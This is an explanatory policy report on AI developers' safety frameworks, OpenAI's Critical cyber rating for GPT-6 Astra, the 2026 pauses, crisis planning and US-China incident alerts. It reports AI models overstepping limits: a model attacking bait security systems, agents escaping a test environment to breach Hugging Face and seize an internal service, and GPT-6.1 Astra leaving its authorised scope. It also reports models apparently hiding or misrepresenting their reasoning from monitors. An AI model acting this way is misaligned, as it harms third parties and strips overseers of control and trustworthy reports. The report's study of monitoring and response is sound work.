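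OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its revenue, can accept or reject the recommendation and can order a halt. A committee of the board oversees them.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

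On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release.

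OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and set out its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

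These results cover only a few systems, while the definition requires "many", so the rating required some judgment. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, which is sensible for a warning threshold.

On the same day, however, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. One safeguard is training the model to refuse, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each such request independently had an 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI therefore also uses software that screens requests and monitors for suspicious accounts, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities.

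OpenAI also had to guard against Astra launching attacks on its own initiative. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation and left nearby security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the reassuring result did not extend to Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company held back later that month for going beyond its authorised scope.

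It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. OpenAI said in its framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and some work on Astra had continued. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that by the time it did, it had specified much stricter controls. Both readings are possible because OpenAI had never defined a Critical standard, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out. A developer that writes the standard after the model exists can set it at a level the model already meets.

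The law may not settle the question either. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that the law does not require, and a court might decide that the promise to halt is one of those practices.

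Since then, a Critical rating has led to restricted access rather than a halt. On 5 November OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker, Mozilla, considered serious. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, which a strict halt would have delayed.

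### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's 2023 pledge to pause training if it could not make its models adequately safe. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and it can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular reports on risk instead.

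Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that he worried about losing fixed thresholds, because the danger could then rise gradually without any single moment that would cause alarm. The condition about a lead is also a weakness, because a company only two months ahead, like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, could decide that its lead was not significant and carry on despite signs of danger. But the old pledge was no firmer in practice, since Anthropic was free to delete it and did.

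OpenAI's framework has a milder exception, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Confirming what a rival has done is difficult. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one. They conclude that developers tend to abandon voluntary restraint under commercial pressure unless somebody verifies and enforces it.

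### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work in 2026.

| Disclosed | What led to it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 July | New kinds of failure while staff used a long-running model | Staff access to that model | Until OpenAI had added tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Signs that Astra might be Critical | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Varied by task; much was still on hold on 18 August |
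| OpenAI, 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | The same events | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Came after its models had breached three organisations during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
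| OpenAI, 25 September | A model in training had reached the internet on 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September (press reports) | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | The release planned for October | Shelved |

Only the pause of 7 August came from a capability threshold. The others followed accidents or bad behaviour, which suggests that the companies' thresholds covered the wrong things, or at least too few. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company's existing tests had not captured the failures behind the first pause.

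The companies made all these decisions themselves. OpenAI's posts about the August pauses do not name the person who ordered them, and no public body had to approve the restart. Most of the pauses were also narrow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training continued while the largest run was on hold. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. However, Anthropic's 31 August disclosure, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, shows that it had stopped some of its riskiest work.

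OpenAI says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But two weeks is a short time, and Astra still came out in early September. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned product while competitors were releasing theirs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a new requirement for "safety cases", which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model will behave as intended. OpenAI accepts that these will slow its releases.

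### Planning without a forecast

A company can stop its own training run, but it cannot recall a model that has copied itself to rented computers or one that thieves are running abroad. Governments would have to respond in those cases, and Mengesha and colleagues think most governments are preparing in the wrong way.

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those ranked highest. Britain's risk register put an influenza pandemic at the top from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations failed against COVID-19 because they did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms. Britain's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and anything officials expect to happen less than once in 100,000 years. Experts disagree too much about AI for such a ranking to work. Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments instead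 work out what they would need to be able to do across many different crises, as military planners already do.

The researchers begin with four classes of crisis: loss of control of an AI system, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, the questions are whether few or many actors hold the technology, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has happened. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the researchers look for a severe scenario to fit each combination. This keeps them from collecting many versions of the same scenario. An older American set of 15 emergency scenarios included 12 about terrorism, which skewed the plans that followed.

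They then list 65 actions a government might need to take, each with a target, such as cutting off access to a deployed model. For every scenario, they ask whether each action would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how effective each action would be and how much it would harm others.

So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65 actions. In loss-of-control scenarios, a response could depend on as many as 12 of the 13, so lacking one ability might make it fail. Governments could improvise more in biological and cyber crises, for which they already have agencies and routines. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every method of setting priorities. But the team judged that mobilizing institutions would decide the outcome in only 4% of scenarios,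 compared with 32% for cutting off a deployed model. Better coordination alone would therefore not prepare a government to stop an emergency.

The researchers stress that these numbers are illustrative. They rated each action themselves, at most twice, and no government has used the method for AI. They also measured what governments need without assessing what any particular government has.

This method, too, relies partly on forecasts. The team compared its scenarios with five possible worlds the British government described for 2030, and found that every scenario could happen in at least two. But only 14% of the scenarios fit "Slow Burn", the world closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Someone confident of that future could reasonably ask for a much shorter list of scenarios.

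### Sharing plans before a crisis

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), an earlier paper by the same lead author, examines why good individual plans may not produce a good overall response. It argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about what happens if prevention fails. For example, the policies have no clear procedure for a model that copies itself out of a company but cannot improve itself, a situation in which control has been lost but no catastrophe has yet occurred. Another example is a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems, which spans two of the usual risk categories.

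Mengesha thinks companies invest too little in this work because each would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefits. He thinks uncertainty makes the problem worse, and cites experiments in which people could avoid a shared disaster by contributing enough money. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to avoid the disaster.

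He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish crisis scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials would compare the plans and might find, for example, that a developer expects a cloud company to shut down a runaway model while the cloud company is waiting for a court order. Companies with better plans could get easier access to public contracts, and a company could lose a deposit if it failed to act as promised.

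A basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. But the companies most willing to file plans may be those that need the least persuasion. Mengesha also warns that organisations could file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, which might make everyone feel safer than they are. Exercises are the best protection against this.

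### What a response plan has to settle

The table applies the minimum contents of a plan to one invented case, in which an unreleased model has copied itself to rented computers.

| Stage | What the plan must settle | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Which signs count, and who has to report them | A cloud company notices an unknown customer running a very large model |
| Confirmation | Who checks, how quickly, and what happens if they are unsure | Government testers compare the model with developers' records within hours |
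| Authority | Who can order action, under which law, and who replaces them if they are away | A named official orders the cloud company to cut the customer off |
| Containment | What to shut down first and what must keep running | The company isolates those computers but leaves hospitals' services alone |
| Communication | Whom to warn, through channels that somebody watches day and night | Other cloud companies and developers hear the same day |
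| Recovery | How to restore services and show that they are safe | Security teams search for more copies and replace stolen passwords |
| Review | Who investigates, and who changes the plan afterwards | Independent investigators publish the cause |

OpenAI already has parts of such a plan for its own systems. Its monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This is a good rule because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. Before the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, staff had let a hacking test continue after an alert. Once someone gives the order, a control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

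OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the real breach of 20 September, it raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person was looking at it three minutes later. The September result is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had built the system with the July attack in mind.

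But much of this monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning. Anonymous sources told Axios that some advanced internal models show signs of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading explanations, as Business Standard reported in November. If this is true, a plan needs other sources of warning, such as network records and reports from cloud companies. And a 35-second stop works only on computers that OpenAI controls.

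An exercise should test a plan under difficult conditions. Organisers could send the first warning at 3am on a Saturday, make the official in charge unavailable and give two agencies conflicting information. They should record how long each step took and repeat the exercise after fixing the problems. A single test message sent at a weekend would have exposed the mailbox problem that delayed Australia's response to the Medicare breach.

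### What governments have rehearsed

Much of the detailed planning for AI emergencies comes from think tanks. RAND has published an outline for responding to a loss of control, and Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience has written about AI security incidents. Mengesha and colleagues find that such work usually covers one class of crisis in depth and ignores the others.

Britain tested its general readiness in 2026 with a National Capabilities Assessment of all 23 of its emergency response capabilities. For the first time, officials had a team challenge the findings. The assessment would be a natural place to plan for AI, but the British risk register treats AI as a long-term trend rather than a possible sudden emergency, and no department is responsible for working out what the whole government would need.

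The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two exercises with companies on AI security incidents in 2024 and published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. The playbook deals more with attacks on AI systems and flaws in them than with models acting on their own. China's national emergency plan, which its leaders revised in 2025, lists AI security among the risks it covers, but that doesn't show that anyone has practised a response. Few of the countries in the World Internet Conference's survey had stable arrangements for joint exercises.

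Mengesha and colleagues recommend that a government start with two steps that require few resources: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking that it has working contacts at AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators. They note that officials had to build such networks when the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic were already under way.

### Alarms that come too often or too late

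Dangerous events are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company runs a million AI agents a day and ten of them do something dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. If each alarm took half an hour to check, staff would spend about 500 hours a day on them. Companies reduce this work by running quick automatic checks first and passing only the most suspicious cases to slower ones. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

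False alarms also harm users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If this happens often, customers will press the company to loosen the safeguards. A government that shuts down a large data centre by mistake could do more harm than many of the incidents it was trying to prevent. Plans should therefore allow small, reversible steps, such as pausing one agent, on weak evidence, and require much stronger evidence for drastic steps.

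A high threshold avoids many false alarms but may trigger a response too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement could be reached later still. A model meets it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by making a generation of improvement take a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace "for several months". If "several" means three, OpenAI could make progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 rate before the model met the second condition. A pause would matter most during those months to people who fear recursive self-improvement above all.

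Earlier warning levels would help, and OpenAI's High level is meant to be one. Developers could also set thresholds for behaviour, such as an agent's first deliberate attempt to avoid monitoring, since behaviour caused most of the pauses in 2026.

### Emergency powers

Someone must have the legal power to disconnect a dangerous system, and American lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). But a government could use such a power to punish a company that had offended it, or to silence an AI service that its critics relied on. Mengesha and colleagues list concentration of power as one of four crises, and a badly designed response to the other three could help cause it.

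Emergency powers also tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it 46 years later. An AI emergency could be especially hard to end, because officials may never be sure they have found every copy of an escaped model.

Lawmakers can reduce these dangers by writing limits on emergency powers into law before an emergency. The law could restrict an order to named systems, make it expire after a few days unless a court or legislature extends it, and require the government to publish its evidence once secrecy is no longer necessary. Sceptics have an obvious reason to want such limits. People who expect a catastrophe also have reason to want them, because companies will be slower to report a dangerous model if they think they could lose their whole business by reporting it.

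## Warning and coordination between countries

A government can order a cloud company to disconnect a dangerous model only within its own territory. If thieves copied an American model and ran it in another country, the US government would need that country's help to stop it. Agents cross borders even more easily. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal belonged to an American company, and Australia found out only when the company sent an email. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent gives an example from China, saying that the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

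One country might also mistake another's accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would reassure the other if AI agents got into the other's critical infrastructure.

A denial alone would not help much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials find an American company's agent inside a power company's network and put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. Washington says it was an accident, as it would in 95% of real accidents but also in 60% of attacks, as a cover story. The Chinese estimate should then fall only to about 21%. Suppose Washington also sends the agent's records, which Chinese engineers can compare with their own. If it would send both the denial and the records in 80% of accidents and 10% of attacks, the estimate should fall to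 about 5%. A warning channel therefore needs to carry evidence as well as assurances, and the receiving country needs people who can check that evidence.

### What Washington and Beijing have announced

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips, the subject China most wants to reopen, out of the talks.

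The two governments announced the channel at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week. They also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of the existing trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which give the channel only one sentence each. They also name its subject differently: the American text refers to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". A week later, Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. So in September the leaders had agreed to have a channel, but apparently had not agreed on how it would work.

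Bessent gave slightly more detail in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release. He did not explain who would send an alert or when.

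Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the next day that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

The main new result concerned weapons. Bessent said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first description would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).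 The understanding goes further than the agreement Xi and President Biden made in Lima in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the Lima agreement is much clearer.

The next opportunity to settle the details is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet there. A wider arrangement looks unlikely, because a White House official said in September that the US would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

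### What the public texts leave out

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash.

Existing definitions of an AI incident differ widely. The World Internet Conference defines one by its consequences, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or lost property, and its report leaves out military uses. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a Geneva security institute, suggests a list that includes theft of a model's weights, deception that gets around safety measures and behaviour outside intended limits. On 5 July, OpenAI found that its agents had taken over an internal software service. The takeover was clearly an incident by GCSP's list, but probably not by the World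 Internet Conference's definition. Under the American proposal, it would have counted only if somebody had judged it a national security event.

It is also unclear who would answer the line on each side. Bessent and He can reach their leaders quickly, which is an advantage, but neither runs an office that tests models or handles cyberattacks. The two governments have separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An accident with a military drone could fall under either arrangement, so officials need to know in advance which line to use.

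The published sentences do not commit a government that receives an alert to reply by a certain time, keep the details secret or hold off retaliation while it checks the facts. They also give AI companies no role, which The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists among the reasons for doubting the system. The companies' absence matters especially in the United States, where developers have no general federal duty to report incidents.

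### Three older warning systems

Governments have solved versions of these problems before. The table sets three older arrangements beside what the public knows of the new one.

| Arrangement | What calls for a message | How quickly | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | A leader decides to send one in an emergency | No deadline | Operators on duty day and night in both capitals |
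| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A release of radioactive material that could matter for safety in another country | "Forthwith" | Countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 version | An event that meets two of four criteria, or any case of certain diseases | Within 24 hours of assessing it | The World Health Organization (WHO) |
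| US–China AI channel, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the American government needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. They installed teleprinters instead of telephones because leaders speaking through interpreters could easily misunderstand each other or answer too quickly. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators exchanged test messages every hour.

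The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship. He used the hotline to tell Moscow what they were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI channel would have a similar purpose. But leaders could also use the hotline to lie. When President Carter protested about the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet help, although Soviet soldiers had just killed the head of that government.

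A channel for AI warnings could use written messages, constant staffing and frequent tests, as the hotline does. It would also need technical staff, because a president cannot tell from another leader's message whether an AI agent is still running.

Governments adopted the nuclear convention five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation two days after the explosion, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only that evening. Under the convention, a country that has an accident must report the accident's time, place and nature, and then send updates on matters such as the cause, the weather and the likely spread of the radiation. Each country also names a contact point that is always available.

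The convention does not penalize countries for failing to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible and no country reported an accident. Other governments at least knew that something had happened, because radiation crosses borders and anyone can measure it. An escaped AI model leaves much less evidence, so an AI agreement would depend more on independent sources, such as cloud companies that notice unusual customers and security firms that study break-ins. The convention's list of what to report would be easier to adapt. A first AI alert could name the model, the systems it had reached, what it was trying to do and whether anyone had stopped it.

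Under the health regulations, officials who discover an outbreak must notify the WHO if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, or it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. GCSP suggests a 72-hour limit for reporting AI incidents. The rules for public health and nuclear power are both stricter, although GCSP says its limit would match existing practice in those fields.

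The criteria in an AI version could be whether a system acted outside its owner's control, whether it could reach computers abroad, whether another government might mistake its actions for an attack, and whether it is still running. They would need careful wording, because the OpenAI agent that reached the internet without permission in May 2026 would have met the first two, and officials would soon stop reading alerts if every such case produced one. Governments could send minor cases to technical staff in a monthly batch and use the urgent line only when a misunderstanding is likely or the system is still spreading.

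The WHO can act on unofficial information without waiting for a government to report. On 31 December 2019 its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and got an answer on 3 January, although the regulations allow 24 hours for a first reply.

The regulations have done less to protect countries that report honestly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days the United States, Britain and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa. The regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions but cannot prevent them. If a government reports an escaped model, other countries might similarly ban its companies' products. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by limiting how the recipient may use an alert,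 for example by ruling out new trade restrictions based only on a voluntary report.

### Testing institutes and the UN panel

An alert is more useful if people in several countries know how to check it. Nine countries and the European Union founded the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, partly to build that ability. The founding members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but China is not a member.

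In one early exercise, the institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages to see whether their safeguards worked as well in other languages as in English. The 2025 exercise on agents covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The institutes were mainly comparing their methods. If testers in Singapore and London run the same test and get different results, they need to find out why before anyone else can rely on either result.

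The network can do this work without a company's private data because the weights of both those models were published for anyone to download. It cannot test a model that a developer has kept internal, look for the warning signs in a training run, or order a company to help. Members that have agreements with developers can see more, but those agreements may forbid them from sharing what they learn with the rest of the network.

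The difference between open and closed models also makes it easier for the United States to check Chinese models than for China to check American ones. Many leading Chinese models are open, so American testers can examine them without asking permission, as the centre now called CAISI did with DeepSeek's. The strongest American models are closed, so if the US government reported a problem with one, Chinese testers would have to rely on whatever records it chose to send.

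The United Nations has a different kind of body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They review existing research and write a yearly report for governments to discuss at a UN meeting on AI governance. They may not tell governments what to do, and their remit excludes military AI.

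The panel could give countries without an institute of their own a shared account of the evidence. It would be of little use in an emergency, because it neither tests models nor receives alerts. Its task is also harder than that of the UN's climate panel, which many people would like to use as its model. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, while AI scientists learn about unreleased models only from the companies that build them. The panel could still point out where companies' claims conflict or where nobody has published data. Because its members come from many regions, governments that distrust both the United States and China may be more willing to believe it.

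### Why a rival might stay silent

A country has the most reason to send an alert when the other side will discover the accident anyway and might misread it. If an American AI agent has already set off alarms at a Chinese power company, the United States benefits from explaining early. If the agent is still inside an American laboratory, an alert would reveal what the laboratory can do and where its security is weak, with no obvious benefit to the United States. The channel is therefore likely to work better for accidents in progress than for near misses, although warnings about near misses would give the other country more time to prepare.

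A rival government could also misuse the alerts. It could use a report of an unrepaired software flaw to attack systems that have the flaw, or report a deliberate attack as an accident to delay the response. A Chinese developer might also expect any report about its model to be used as evidence in the dispute over copying American models. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of those models. China denies the accusation.

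Another concern is that talks could replace restraint, because leaders who are asked to slow a dangerous race can point to the dialogue and carry on. Recent events give this some support. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent said of the AI race that "we must stay ahead". The Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command less than a week after Xi's visit to Washington.

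But this complaint doesn't apply well to a phone line. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", so it isn't clear that the phone line is displacing anything better. It might even make competition a little safer, as the 1963 hotline did while both sides went on building missiles. The complaint would be fairer if either government cited the dialogue as a reason to drop testing or safeguards at home.

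### Whether contact survives a quarrel

Supporters of a channel reply that rivals can keep up narrow, practical contact even when relations are bad. The best example is a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to prevent incidents at sea. Their officers met regularly to discuss dangerous encounters, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Unofficial talks on AI between Brookings and Tsinghua University have also continued through periods of tension. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes this to mutual interest rather than trust.

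The record of official contact between the United States and China is much worse. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several military dialogues as well as talks on climate change and law enforcement. The two defence ministries still had an emergency telephone line. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use it, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, as ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* recounts. The equipment worked, but Beijing treated talking as a favour it could withhold. China-US Focus calls an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value" because of such failures.

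Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, they propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks too, in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024, which is too long a gap for an emergency line.

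American politics can also end a dialogue. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI. That channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, as did the State Department post of one of the officials who led it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The present dialogue depends heavily on Trump, Bessent and their relations with Beijing. Being part of the trade talks also makes it vulnerable, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and China has threatened to retaliate over the chip restrictions.

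The exchange of technical alerts matters most, and the naval example suggests how to protect it. Permanent officials should handle the alerts, in offices that would exist whoever was president, and their line should stay open even if ministers cancel their meetings. Scheduled test messages would help here too. If Beijing stopped answering them during a quarrel over Taiwan, Washington would know before an accident that it needed another route, perhaps through a third country such as Singapore.

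## Where the agreement stops: binding rules, open models and slowing down

Warning lines, tests and incident reports help governments find out what AI systems are doing. People who support all three still disagree about what governments should do with that information. Some want a law that makes developers submit powerful models for review, while others would rely on developers' promises. They also disagree about whether developers should publish powerful models for anyone to download and whether AI development should slow down.

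### Promises or legal duties

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and then an external auditor will check that the monitoring works, and both will report their findings to a committee of independent directors. The one-page accord has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

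The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" that day but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

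The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would replace the promise with a legal duty. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially changed version of one, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. The news site MeriTalk contrasts this with Trump's executive order of 2 June, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

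Three broader proposals followed within weeks: the revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff and a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | What the government could do | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Nothing | Six companies and the president |
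| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Delay a release for up to 60 days and generally insist on its recommendations | One Democrat, one Republican |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, but not set binding safety standards | A Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the licence a model needs for release | A Democrat |
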